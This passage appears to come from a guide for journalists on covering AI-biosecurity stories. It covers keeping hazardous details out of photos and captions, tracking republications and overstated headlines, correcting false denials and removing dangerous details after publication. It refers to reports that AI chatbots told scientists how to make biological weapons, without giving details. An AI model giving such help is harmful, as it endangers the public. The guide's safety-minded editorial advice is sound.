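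The picture could show the company's offices or the toxicologists at work. A screenshot of the log might be legible when enlarged, and a stock photograph of a microbe may have the agent's name in its caption or file name. Fox Business named the virus from one of Anthropic's cases in both its article and a photo caption.

### After publication

The reporter can search for retellings over the next few days, starting with partners that republish the text. The Nightly, an Australian site, put the line "Expert admits AI will 'kill' people" above the first sentence of Volz's story about uncertain evidence. MIT's Media Lab posted an excerpt of the earlier investigation, Gabriel Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, that kept the most vivid examples but left out the companies' replies and the sceptics. Newser wrote in *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'*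 (2026) that chatbots were "quietly teaching" people to build weapons. Ynetnews did attribute the claim in its headline, *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Because other sites will excerpt a story, its most alarming paragraph should name the source of the claim and state the doubts about it.

Chasing every error would take weeks and draw attention to pages that few people read, so it makes sense to contact outlets that have a large audience, accuse someone falsely or add a dangerous detail. Outlets can also wrongly deny a true story, as AI Directory did when it posted a supposed fact check claiming that no credible reporting supported the existence of the New York Times transcripts. A short note beside the original story, giving the number of transcripts, who read them and what kinds of detail the newspaper withheld, would answer such denials.

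If a newspaper has published a dangerous detail, it should remove it from its website, app, audio version and newsletter archive, and ask its partners to do the same. The correction can say that editors removed a technical detail for safety reasons, without identifying it. Printed copies and screenshots will survive, so the newsroom should also warn the company or agency that could limit the damage.

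A few weeks later, the reporter can ask the company whether the repair has lasted. Court cases take longer. If a court acquits the doctor in Gujarat, or hears that the chatbot's advice was useless, the newspapers that reported his arrest should give that news as much prominence as they gave the arrest.
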